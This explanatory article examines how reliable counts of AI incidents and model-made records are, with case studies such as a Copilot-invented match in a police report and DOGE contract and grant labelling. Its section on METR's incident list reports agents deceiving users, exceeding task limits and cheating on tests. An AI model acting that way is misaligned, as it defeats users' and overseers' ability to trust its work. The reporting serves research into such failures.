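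Newport also argued that language models can't scheme, because they only continue a text plausibly. That argument affects what to call the incidents, but not whether, for example, someone's files disappeared.

In later counts, the trend depends heavily on which months are compared. The centre now runs the project as the Loss of Control Observatory, which reported that incidents nearly doubled in July 2026. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) gives 158 incidents for June and 306 for July. (The rise is 93.67%, as the article's text says, not the 93.76% in its headline.) July averaged 9.9 incidents a day, slightly below the 10.0 a day in the last month of the original study, although The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) presents July as a record. If the observatory's method stayed the same, incidents had fallen by June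 and then returned to about their earlier rate.

The OECD monitor then added an entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), based on news about this count. That one entry represents more than 300 incidents in another database, so anyone who combines the two databases will count some incidents twice.

The 698 incidents may include many false positives and still be a small fraction of what happened. A failure enters the count only if someone notices it, thinks it matters and posts about it on X. Software developers posted most of the observatory's 2026 cases, according to Eastern Eye (2026), and many companies don't let their staff share such material.

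### Incidents that companies chose to publish

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, keeps a much shorter list of cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives three sources for its 44 entries:

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models | 18 |
| Public documents, searched by an agent | 24 |
| Companies that shared cases anonymously | 2 |

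For the second group, METR had an agent search public documents, and included every individual incident described in enough detail. Of the 24 incidents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about its models' abilities and risks, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. These counts depend on how much detail each company publishes about its failures, and a company that publishes nothing won't appear at all, so they don't show that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's.

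The 18 cases from METR's own tests aren't a representative sample either. METR found more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating and, after a quick review, kept the ones it considered most interesting. A share calculated from the list, such as the 25 of 44 cases that involved both deception and exceeding the task's limits, therefore reflects METR's selection and can't be used to estimate how agents usually behave.

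METR used Claude Opus 4.7 to grade severity within each of several broad levels. Seven of the incidents involve that model, and the public accounts often give little detail on which to base a grade. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or catch. No agent on the list took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from its logs, but an agent that had done so would be less likely to appear there. The list is good evidence that certain failures have happened, but METR doesn't present it as a measure of how often they happen.

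### Separating harm, exposure and reporting

Mengesha and colleagues offer a way to interpret counts like these. They argue that a raw count mixes three things, which can be written as a product:

recorded incidents = uses in which harm could occur × harms per use × share of harms recorded

If AI use grows 2.5-fold and people become twice as likely to report a failure, recorded incidents rise fivefold even though each use is as risky as before. That would be enough to produce the rise in Shaffer Shane and colleagues' study of 698 incidents. They acknowledge that they don't have the total number of interactions, so they can't tell whether models became more likely to misbehave.

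The OECD's 2026 analysis, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, avoids part of this problem by comparing 14 themes by their share of coverage, which does not necessarily change when the press writes more about AI in general. But the shares still measure press attention, and a theme's share can fall while its harms increase.

Mengesha and colleagues instead estimate harm and exposure separately, starting from a precisely worded question. Their worked example asks about conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. In how many does the chatbot encourage these thoughts or fail to discourage them? They compared 2024 with 2025, and the sources gave very different rates of growth:

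| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching records, OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6-fold |
| Separate cases among those records | 1 | 3 | 3-fold |
| Matching records, AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| Estimated conversations of this kind (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3-fold |
| Estimated harmful responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |

Counting the people or conversations described in the records would have made the count less reliable. The 12 records in the AI Incident Database for 2025 covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, compared with two instances in 2024. Nearly all of the 2025 instances came from two records, one based on OpenAI's figures for users with suicidal thoughts and the other on a survey of harmful chatbot characters.

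By the estimates in the last two rows, total harm rose while harm per conversation fell from 0.6 to 0.33. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating" (more people are exposed, but each use is less risky). The other possible trends are "escalating", "concentrating" (fewer people exposed, at greater risk) and "receding". After allowing for errors of up to a factor of 2 in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, they give "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "escalating" 9.8% and no clear trend 31.6%.

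The fall in harm per conversation rests on less evidence than the table suggests. Mengesha and colleagues calculated harmful responses by multiplying the number of conversations by the share of bad answers, so dividing harm by the number of conversations simply returns that share. The share comes from OpenAI's tests of its own models on deliberately difficult conversations, and the researchers applied it to every chatbot. The true rate in ordinary conversations is probably lower, and other companies' products may not have improved at the same pace.

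Even so, this method makes the assumptions visible, so a critic can replace the 0.33 with a better figure and recalculate. It also allows an answer of "unknown", which Mengesha and colleagues gave for cyberattacks and deepfake scams that use AI, because attackers don't declare their attempts and failed attacks go unreported.

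## What happened when faulty records reached newspapers and governments?

Faulty records cause most of their harm when people rely on them. In the first of the five cases below, a rule-based program produced the records, and in the second, school staff entered them in a form. Language models produced some or all of the records in the other three. Some of the errors only embarrassed the people who published them, but others may have changed a decision. Showing that an error changed a decision requires evidence that the decision-makers had the faulty record in time, relied on it, and would otherwise have chosen differently. The last condition is the hardest to establish because officials usually have several reasons for a decision.

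### FiveThirtyEight's map of Nigerian kidnappings

On 14 April 2014, the armed group Boko Haram abducted more than 200 girls from a school in Chibok, in north-eastern Nigeria. FiveThirtyEight, a US data journalism site, then used GDELT for two posts on kidnapping trends in Nigeria since the early 1980s. According to OpenNews' *GDELT and the Problem of Decontextualized Data* (2014), the site reported 2,285 kidnappings in the first four months of 2014, including 151 on the day of the Chibok abduction. The second post, on 13 May, mapped the kidnappings over time.

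GDELT's records come from media reports, so the 151 "kidnappings" were mostly repeated reports of one abduction. The number of news stories in GDELT had also grown enormously since the 1980s, which would have produced a rising line even if kidnappings had stayed constant. When a report didn't name a place, GDELT put the kidnapping at a default point in the middle of the country. On the map this looked like a cluster of kidnappings in Kaduna state, far from most of Boko Haram's violence.

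FiveThirtyEight first tried to fix the trend by dividing the number of kidnapping records each day by GDELT's total records for that day. This corrects for growth in the database, but not for multiple reports of the same event. If GDELT holds 100 kidnapping records out of 10,000 in one year and 300 out of 30,000 in a later year, the share is 1% both times, so the false rise disappears. But if one more abduction attracts 150 reports in the later year, the share rises by half, to about 1.5% (450 out of 30,150).

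FiveThirtyEight's readers relied on the posts. Erin Simpson, a social scientist who had worked closely with GDELT's users, explained the mistake on Twitter the day the map appeared. Someone who knew Nigeria could also have spotted it without opening the database. OpenNews points out that militants in the Niger Delta used kidnapping much more often in the 2000s than Boko Haram did later, yet the chart showed a far lower daily average of kidnappings for that decade than for the first five months of 2014.

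FiveThirtyEight added a long correction, which Salon reprinted in full. The editors wrote that they should have referred only to "media reports of kidnappings" and should not have published the animated map. They also acknowledged that GDELT sometimes fails to remove duplicates because media reports often conflict, as those about Chibok did. Wang and colleagues' later test of GDELT's protest records showed that the problem went well beyond Nigeria. The error misinformed readers and embarrassed the site, but nothing in the correction suggests that an official acted on the posts.

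### The school shootings that schools couldn't confirm

People can produce equally bad records without software. The US Education Department collects data on civil rights and safety from every public school. In spring 2018, it reported that nearly 240 schools, or 0.2% of all schools, had at least one school-related shooting in the 2015–16 school year.

For NPR's *The School Shootings That Weren't* (2018), the US public radio network contacted every one of those schools repeatedly over three months. Child Trends, a nonprofit research organisation, helped to analyse the data. NRA-ILA's *The School Shootings That Weren't* (2018), a page from the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, reprints NPR's breakdown of the replies:

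| Result of NPR's check | Number |
|---|---|
| NPR confirmed a shooting, through the school or media reports | 11 |
| The school or district denied the incident or couldn't confirm it | 161 |
| Something happened, but it didn't fit the government's definition | At least 4 |
| The school didn't reply | About a quarter, or roughly 60 |

NPR's summary, that more than two-thirds of the reported incidents never happened, slightly overstates the finding because the 161 include cases that a district could not confirm. The official figure is still badly wrong. Even if all 60 or so schools that did not respond had had a shooting, the total would be about 71, less than a third of what the department reported.

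Lohr, in *School Shootings That Weren't*, calls the result unsurprising because school shootings are so rare that even a low rate of mistakes can produce an error of this size. Suppose 100,000 schools fill in the form, 15 of them have had a shooting, and 0.2% of the others enter a number in the wrong box. The department then receives about 200 false reports and 15 true ones, so 93% of the reported shootings are false even though nearly every school answered correctly.

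The department's figure appeared while parents and lawmakers were asking whether school shootings were becoming more common. Child Trends' *Data sources make it difficult to know how many school shootings happen* (2018) reports much lower totals for the same school year: the campaign group Everytown for Gun Safety counted as many as 29 school shootings, *The Washington Post* 10, and the FBI two incidents with active shooters. Part of the difference comes from what each list counts, since an active shooter is a much narrower category than any gunfire at a school. But none of the three totals is close to 240, and comparing them would have given anyone good reason to check the department's figure.

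NPR's check gave the public a confirmed minimum of 11 in place of the department's number. It also gave a gun lobby something to publish, and any campaign group that inflates a count, even by accident, risks giving its opponents similar material. The original error misinformed a debate, which can do real harm but is different from an error that someone can trace to a particular decision.

### A football match that never took place

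In autumn 2025, West Midlands Police advised Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group on the risks of Aston Villa's home match against the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The group, which recommends safety conditions for large events, decided that Maccabi's fans could not attend. In a report for a later meeting of the group, the police stated that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. That match never took place, and Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, had invented it in response to a search.

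The match was one of eight inaccuracies in the report listed by the chief inspector of constabulary, Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*. The other seven concerned disorder in Amsterdam in November 2024, when Maccabi played the Dutch club Ajax. Four of them were:

| What the police wrote about Amsterdam | What the inspectorate found |
|---|---|
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders told inspectors they had deployed 1,200 |
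| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | Someone threw one Maccabi fan into a canal |
| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | Official reports mention one assault on one driver |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing |

The figure of 5,000 officers may be real but from a different event, a mistake people can evidently make without a language model. The Dutch commanders said they had told the British police that they understood France had used 5,000 officers for a match in Paris. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, later called the number a "professional assumption", according to *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs on the Home Affairs Committee.

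How much the invented match contributed to the ban depends on when the advisory group saw it:

| Date in 2025 | What happened | Was the invented match included? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October | Police brief the group in person | No |
| 10 October | A police commander writes to the group's chair with inaccurate claims about Amsterdam | No |
| 16 October | Police brief the group again, and it bans away fans | No |
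| 24 October | The group reconsiders, using the written report | Yes |
| 6 November | The match goes ahead without away fans | |

The invented match therefore can't have led the group to impose the ban on 16 October. At most, it helped to keep the ban in place after 24 October, and it was a minor item in a report of eight or nine pages. The JC, a British Jewish newspaper, reports that Guildford told MPs the match was irrelevant. The headline of Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* (2026) overstated what Guildford had admitted by putting the AI error "behind" the decision to ban the fans.

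AI's overall contribution is harder to dismiss. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam also came from Copilot. The committee says an AI search supplied some of the questionable information in the letter of 10 October, six days before the ban. That letter included the claim about people in the river, but the committee doesn't specify which claims came from the search. Cooke found that the police didn't repeat the letter's inaccuracies to the group on 16 October, but he thought the commanders would have had them in mind when they decided what to recommend.

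Before that recommendation, the police had planned for away fans to attend, and the committee describes their view of events in Amsterdam as the "tipping point". They also had other reasons for concern, including reliable intelligence that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to arm themselves before the match. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits what one already believes, had influenced both the recommendation and how strongly the police argued for it. Exaggerated claims about Amsterdam, some of them from Copilot, probably strengthened the case for the ban, but nobody has shown that the group would have decided differently without Copilot.

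The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), a watchdog, gives the written report a larger role, stating that the report of 24 October "underpinned" the decision to ban the fans (IOPC, 2026). That conflicts with Cooke's timeline unless the IOPC means the decision to keep the ban. The difference matters because the group's chair had promised a completely fresh look at the evidence and asked for information "capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it".

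Journalists found the first faults by going back to the sources. *The Sunday Times* obtained a police document and asked the Dutch police about it, who didn't recognise parts of the account. The JC obtained official Dutch reports that contradicted it. Tracing the invented match to Copilot took longer. Birmingham Live's *West Midlands police chief's second apology to MPs in full* (2026) sets out Guildford's changing explanations. On 1 December, he told MPs that the match came from "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January, he said that officers had "basically Googled" it and that the force didn't use AI. He then wrote to the committee's chair that the error "arose as result of a use of Microsoft Co Pilot". He said he had learned this only the previous Friday and had honestly believed his earlier answers.

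The committee accepted that Guildford hadn't intended to mislead it, but criticised him for not learning of the error sooner, because others in the force knew by 6 January. A call to the police in London, where West Ham play, could have exposed the error before the report went out.

Written rules had not prevented the error. The JC reports that on 17 September, a month before the ban, an ethics panel had asked about Copilot training. An assistant chief constable replied that the force already had a policy on permitted uses and was still working out what training was needed. The committee later saw evidence that whoever used Copilot for the report was not authorised to.

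The ban stood. The home secretary said in January 2026 that she no longer had confidence in Guildford, and the police watchdog, the IOPC, confirmed on 16 January that he was retiring. In March, the force's use of Copilot was still suspended, according to Police Oracle's *Police chief ‘absolutely determined’ to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (2026). By late August, the IOPC was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member, who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The IOPC stressed that notices of investigation don't necessarily lead to disciplinary proceedings.

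### Contracts marked "munchable"

In March 2025, Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, built a tool to find contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could cancel. He worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that Elon Musk then ran. ProPublica (2025), a nonprofit newsroom, reports that Lavingia finished the first version on his second day. The tool used older OpenAI models to produce a table of contracts with their numbers, values and a label for whether each was "munchable", meaning the VA could do without it.

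The program used a model first to extract details such as the contract's total value, then to decide whether the contract was "munchable". According to ProPublica's analysis of the prompts, the model received only the first 10,000 characters of each document, about 2,500 words, at both steps. The instructions exempted "direct patient care" but didn't define "core medical/benefits" or explain what made a consultant necessary.

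The tool valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, a total of more than $34 billion, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Sorting the table by value would have revealed the repeated figure. Experts told ProPublica that public databases already held the correct amounts, so a model had no need to guess them.

The labels had a different problem, because they depended on a poor rule that a more accurate model would just have applied more consistently. The tool flagged a contract to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in developing cancer treatments, and the VA later cancelled the contract. The model may have done what the prompt asked, since maintaining laboratory equipment isn't direct patient care in the narrow sense. The experts objected that doctors and nurses depend on a great deal of work that patients never see.

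The VA received the list, but how far it relied on it is much less clear. The tool flagged more than 2,000 of the VA's about 76,000 contracts, or roughly 2.6%. The VA said it had ended nearly 600 contracts overall, and ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled. If officials had ignored the list and cancelled 600 contracts at random, about 16 of those would have been on it anyway. The real overlap may be far larger than two dozen, but the known overlap alone is weak evidence that the list determined which contracts the VA cancelled.

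Lavingia said that staff reviewed every contract before any cancellation and corrected the tool's errors, and a VA spokesman described several rounds of review. The quality of human review depends on how much time and information reviewers have, and they may defer to a label they have already seen. In an earlier round of cuts, before Lavingia arrived, some VA staff had only hours to defend a contract, and one email limited their reasons to 255 characters. ProPublica doesn't show that later reviewers worked under the same limits.

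The faults became public because a source gave ProPublica the code and the flagged contracts. The reporters showed them to half a dozen specialists in AI and government purchasing, who all judged the program flawed. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, notes that the government hadn't disclosed AI's role in choosing which contracts to cut. However, Lavingia had posted a version of the code online in late March.

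DOGE dismissed Lavingia after he gave an interview about the work, and VA officials declined to say whether they would keep using the tool. Members of Congress pressed the VA for a full list of cancelled contracts. ProPublica reports that Democrats on the Senate veterans' committee counted 655, dozens more than on the VA's own lists, which also contained significant errors. Without an accurate list of cancellations, outsiders can't tell how often the VA followed the tool. The dollar-value errors are established, but no one has shown that they caused a particular cancellation. The labels are more likely to have affected decisions, at least by determining which contracts staff had to look at first.

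### Humanities grants and an undefined label

DOGE's work at the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds research and culture, is better documented because people who lost their grants sued. A former DOGE employee testified that he had used ChatGPT to identify grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). According to the Miami Herald, he said he hadn't defined "DEI" in his prompts and didn't know how ChatGPT understood the term. The results went into a spreadsheet alongside recommendations from the agency's staff.

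A project that doesn't define its label in a codebook can't calculate an error rate. Two people could disagree about whether a grant for a history of women's colleges is "DEI-related", with no written rule to settle the question. In one respect, this is worse than the invented football match, because anyone could check whether West Ham had played Maccabi Tel Aviv.

Officials acted on the review in April 2025, when the agency's acting chairman sent letters cancelling more than 1,400 grants. According to the SDNY Blog, which follows the federal court in Manhattan, Judge Colleen McMahon found that DOGE officials had "exercised decisive authority" over which grants to end. These officials had asked for a review of Biden administration grants for links to DEI, "environmental justice" and "gender ideology". ChatGPT's labels therefore influenced terminations much more directly than the VA tool is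 known to have done. But the officials had their aims before ChatGPT labelled the grants, and they might have ended many of the same grants with a different list.

On 7 May 2026, McMahon ruled for the grant recipients. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026) reports that she found that the law governing the agency did not authorise the terminations and that they violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection. She permanently blocked the government from enforcing them. *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026), a summary by the law firm Feldesman, adds that the order required the agency to reinstate the grants and barred the government from using their funding of more than $100 million for anything else.

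The government had argued that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any sorting of grants by viewpoint. McMahon rejected this argument, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument", according to the Free Speech Center. Officials who act on a model's labels should expect courts to hold them responsible for those labels.

McMahon's main objections in the ruling were that the officials had no authority to end the grants and had discriminated by viewpoint. Perfectly accurate labels would not have fixed either problem. The case is strong evidence that labels made by a model can contribute to a large government decision, but it does not show how often ChatGPT labels grants correctly.

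### How journalists tested the records

Journalists did much of the checking in these cases, and their most useful checks relied on evidence from outside the dataset. NPR asked the schools, and *The Sunday Times* asked the Dutch police. Neither could have found the faults by checking whether the records were complete or consistently formatted. But direct contact is slow. NPR spent three months on about 240 schools and got no reply from a quarter of them. A newsroom with 10,000 records would have to contact a sample or focus on the records that matter most to its story.

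ProPublica's method works when reporters can obtain the program as well as its output. The reporters found the repeated $34 million by comparing the extracted values with the contracts, and they learned from the prompts that the model had been given only the opening pages. Someone with only the finished table could have noticed the repeated value but couldn't have known how little text the model had been given. The reporters then searched the flagged contracts for ones that had been cancelled, which is a separate question from whether the tool was accurate.

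*The New York Times* went further with its own tool for the Epstein documents, measuring the tool's errors against pages that a person had labelled. The tool worked well for the narrow purpose of helping reporters skip repeated material, though it could still have led them to miss a new page by wrongly flagging it as a repeat. FiveThirtyEight did no comparable test before it published its map. If it had opened a few dozen of the articles behind the 151 "kidnappings" of 14 April, it probably would not have published the map.

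## How can errors be measured and corrected?

Opening a few dozen articles would have exposed an error as large as FiveThirtyEight's, but measuring a small error rate requires a larger sample.

### How many records to check

The size of the sample depends on the error rate people expect and the margin they can accept:

records to check = 1.96² × error rate × (1 − error rate) ÷ margin²

To estimate an error rate near 5% to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence, people need to check 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.02², or about 456 records. A margin of 1 point requires about 1,825. The size of the dataset makes little difference unless the dataset is small. The number needed falls from 456 to about 436 for a dataset of 10,000 records and about 313 for one of 1,000.

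The 2-point margin applies only to the dataset as a whole. If the 456 records come evenly from 20 counties, each county contributes about 23, and the margin for a single county is about 9 points.

A random sample can also miss the records that matter most. Suppose a campaign group has 10,000 misconduct records, and its headline finding is that 12 people died in custody. A random sample of 456 records has a 57% chance of including none of those 12. The group should check all 12 and look for deaths that the model coded as injuries.

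The group then has to weight these extra checks or keep them separate. Suppose it checks all 200 records that mention a death and finds 20 errors. It also checks a random 4% of the other 9,800 records, which is 392, and finds 12 errors. Each of the 392 stands for 25 records, so the dataset contains about 20 + 12 × 25 = 320 errors, or 3.2%. Combining the two checks without weighting would overstate the error rate at 5.4% (32 errors in 592 records).

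A record can match its source and still be a duplicate, so checkers also need to search the dataset for other records of the same event. If an event has two records, each counts as half an event. Suppose 400 of the 456 sampled records have no duplicate and the other 56 have one each. The sample then represents 400 + 56 ÷ 2 = 428 events, so the 10,000 records describe about 9,390 events.

### Checking what the model rejected

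These checks measure only precision. Measuring recall also requires checking a random sample of the items the model rejected, and that sample is less informative when relevant items are rare. In the earlier example of a search that returned 10,000 pages, the filter rejected 9,330, of which 20 described misconduct. A random sample of 456 rejected pages would contain about one of those 20. Finding one would suggest that the filter had missed about 20 pages, but the 95% range would run from 1 to about 113, which corresponds to a recall between 61% and nearly 100%.

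Checkers can narrow this range by sampling more heavily from pages that scored just below the filter's threshold, then weighting the results. But checking rejected pages can't reveal events the search never found. Checkers need an outside list to identify those, and they can also use its overlap with the dataset to estimate the total number of events.

### Correcting a total

An audit sample can correct a total as well as measure its errors. Suppose a model labels 30% of 10,000 records as state violence, and experts code a random 500 of them without seeing its labels. Within the sample, the model labels 31% as state violence and the experts 25%, so the model's figure is 6 points too high. The group can apply the same correction to the full dataset:

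corrected share = model's share of all records + (experts' share − model's share in the sample) = 30% + (25% − 31%) = 24%

The corrected total is 2,400 records instead of 3,000. As a share of the dataset, this is slightly lower than the 25% the experts found in the sample, because the model happened to label a slightly larger share of the sample as state violence than of the whole dataset.

The correction is more precise when the model and the experts disagree less often. Suppose the model wrongly labelled 40 of the 500 records as state violence and missed 10 that were. The corrected estimate would have a margin of about 2.7 points, compared with 3.8 points for the experts' labels alone. Without the model, the experts would have to code about 970 records to get the same margin. If the model had instead wrongly labelled 90 and missed 60, its uncorrected estimate would still be 6 points too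 high, but the margin after correction would grow to 4.8 points. The group would then do better to use only the experts' labels.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this approach for averages, regression coefficients and other statistics. It works without any assumption that the model is accurate, but it does have other conditions. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, list three:

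1. The checked and unchecked records come from the same population, which random selection ensures.
2. Nobody trained the model on the checked records. Otherwise its errors look too small and the range is too narrow. A project that keeps rewriting its prompt until the model does well on the audit sample creates a similar problem.
3. The information the model needs is available for every record.

The first condition can easily fail. If experts skip records with dead links, and those records contain more mistakes, the correction will be too small. Song and colleagues show that using only the experts' labels doesn't solve this kind of problem, because those labels come from an unrepresentative sample.

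*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) introduced a related method, design-based supervised learning. Experts can check some kinds of record more often than others, as long as every record has a known, nonzero chance of being checked. If a checked record had a 5% chance of selection, the gap between the expert's label and the predicted one is multiplied by 20, because the record represents 20 like it. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found that this method usually made better use of expert labels than prediction-powered inference did, but sometimes gave anomalous results that the researchers couldn't explain.

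Both methods treat the experts' labels as correct, although experts often disagree. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026), two people code the audit sample. An adjudicator then decides the labels for most of the records they disagree on, and also for a random share of those they agree on, because both coders can make the same mistake. In the paper's simulations, this design reduced the typical error of the estimates by 10% to 17% compared with using only the adjudicated labels.

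A corrected total doesn't show which of the 3,000 records are wrong, so a campaigner who wants to name the units responsible still has to check each record.

### How often model labels lead to wrong conclusions

Errors do more damage when people use the labels to compare groups. A model that overcounts state violence more in one region than in others can create a difference that doesn't exist, though a comparison may still be roughly right if the model overcounts by the same proportion everywhere. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time.

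*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often using a model's labels instead of human ones changes a study's conclusion. Eighteen models repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets, producing 13 million labels. The study then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether British Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, it ran the same statistical test on the human labels and the model's labels and compared the conclusions.

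| Source of labels | False difference found | Real difference missed | Real difference reversed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The first column of percentages covers hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, and the next two cover hypotheses where they showed one. The overall risk is the average of the error rates for these two groups. The study's headline range of 31% to 50% is therefore not the share of published findings that are wrong.

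Baumann and colleagues found that high accuracy didn't guarantee a correct conclusion. On one task, a model with an F1 score of 96% still gave the wrong conclusion 16% of the time. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was 69.7%. An advocate who tries several combinations and reports only one could therefore find support for many false claims. The researchers recommend choosing the models and prompts in advance and reporting every result.

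The study counts a conclusion as wrong if its statistical significance differs from that of the result based on human labels, even if the result moved only slightly across the usual threshold. False differences were most common near that threshold, at close to 70%. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and a current model would probably do better. But accuracy is only weakly linked to correct conclusions, so users should still test a current model on their own comparison.

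Human labels were the best protection against false differences. Using only 100 human labels and no model labels produced false differences in about 10% of cases, compared with 30% to 38% for simply mixing human and model labels. The statistical corrections greatly reduced false differences, but missed real ones up to 60 percentage points more often than simple mixing did. On average, using 1,000 human labels alone had an overall risk of error of about 20%, lower than any method that used model labels.

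This seems to conflict with the state violence example, in which the model's labels helped almost as much as another 500 expert labels would have. The difference probably comes from how closely the model's labels matched the experts'. Many of the 37 tasks were hard for the models, and poor labels add little to a good sample.

### Can agents check agents?

Human checks are slow, so some projects use agents to do the checking. The AI Committee, a system built by Vallabhaneni and colleagues, divides the work among specialised agents:

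1. One agent discards records that are off topic before the system opens their source pages.
2. Two others classify the type of page and rate how reliable the source is.
3. A fact-checking agent compares the record with the page.
4. A fixed set of rules rejects the record if the page doesn't support it or the source has a low rating.
5. A repair agent tries to correct rejected records, and another agent looks for further records on the same page.
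6. The remaining steps standardise formats, remove exact duplicates and discard records with blank or nonsensical values.

The researchers tested it on three sets of records that an AI tool had collected from the web: 125 records of natural disasters in Haiti and Cameroon, 95 of police misconduct in the United States, and 83 of downloads of COVID-19 tracing apps. Three public health researchers independently prepared the reference sets.

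| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Average cost per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, GPT-4o-mini | 92.7% | 78.7% | 85.1% | $0.30 |
| Committee, o4-mini | 92.7% | 61.7% | 74.1% | $3.09 |
| Committee, GPT-5 | 100.0% | 66.7% | 79.7% | $6.40 |
| Single agent, GPT-5 | 89.5% | 58.9% | 71.0% | $4.95 |
| Rule-based cleaning | 92.4% | 58.2% | 71.4% | Not given |

The 14.1-point gain in F1 that the study highlights comes from comparing a committee using GPT-4o-mini with a single agent using GPT-5. When both used GPT-5, the gain was 8.7 points. The rule-based program had almost the same precision as the best committee, so the committee's main advantage was in keeping or repairing good records. Recall here is the share of reference records that the final table contained. It doesn't measure how many disasters or misconduct cases the original search missed.

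Vallabhaneni and colleagues then removed or reduced one component at a time from the GPT-4o-mini version. The table shows some of the results:

| Change | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 78.7% | 85.1% |
| No formatting agent | 92.1% | 41.1% | 56.9% |
| No relevance check | 78.9% | 68.1% | 73.1% |
| Minimal fact-checker | 83.6% | 65.2% | 73.3% |
| No page classification | 94.1% | 67.4% | 78.5% |
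| No repair agent | 95.9% | 66.7% | 78.7% |
| No source rating | 91.4% | 73.0% | 81.2% |
| No fact-checker | 92.4% | 76.6% | 83.8% |

Removing the agent that standardises dates and numbers caused the largest loss, perhaps because records in the wrong format no longer matched the reference set. The repair agent raised recall by 12 points but lowered precision by about 3, so some of its repairs were probably wrong.

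Removing the fact-checker lowered F1 by only 1.3 points, while using a minimal version lowered it by 11.8. A weak checker may do more harm than none, because it can reject good records as well as approve bad ones. The 1.3-point drop could easily be due to chance. All the published recall figures fit a combined reference set of 141 records, and if that is the set's size, removing the fact-checker lost only three of them.

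The researchers acknowledge that they developed the prompts mainly on GPT-4o-mini, which may explain why it beat stronger models. The system still had trouble with paywalls and complex web pages, and its models could still invent or misread information. The reference sets allowed some leeway on dates because web pages often give them ambiguously. The source-rating agent relies on what the model learned about a website in training. The researchers saw no mistaken ratings in their tests, but an agent that rates well-known sites as reliable could have approved the false story on MSN about Dave Fanning.

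### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

A project could have several models check each record. If three checkers each miss 10% of wrong records and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 0.1% of wrong records. If they always make the same mistakes, all three will miss 10%, and the second and third checks will catch no additional errors.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured where models fall between these extremes. They asked models which of two answers was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. Their main panel had ten judges, made up of five small open models with two prompts each. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.206. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

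independent judges = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation) = 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

Stronger models were right more often but shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as if their errors had been independent.

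Using models from different companies may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found that strong models from different companies shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more shared errors among accurate models, but found that a common developer or architecture increased them further. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge.

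Adding weaker models makes a panel more independent but not necessarily more accurate. A panel of six strong and five small models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok. These tests involved choosing between answers, so the exact correlations between models may differ for event records.

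Models whose errors are otherwise independent may still all approve a false record if they check it against the same false article. Comparing the models' answers is still an easy way to find records that a person should check, but the audit sample also has to include records on which the models agree.

### Why people accept a machine's answer

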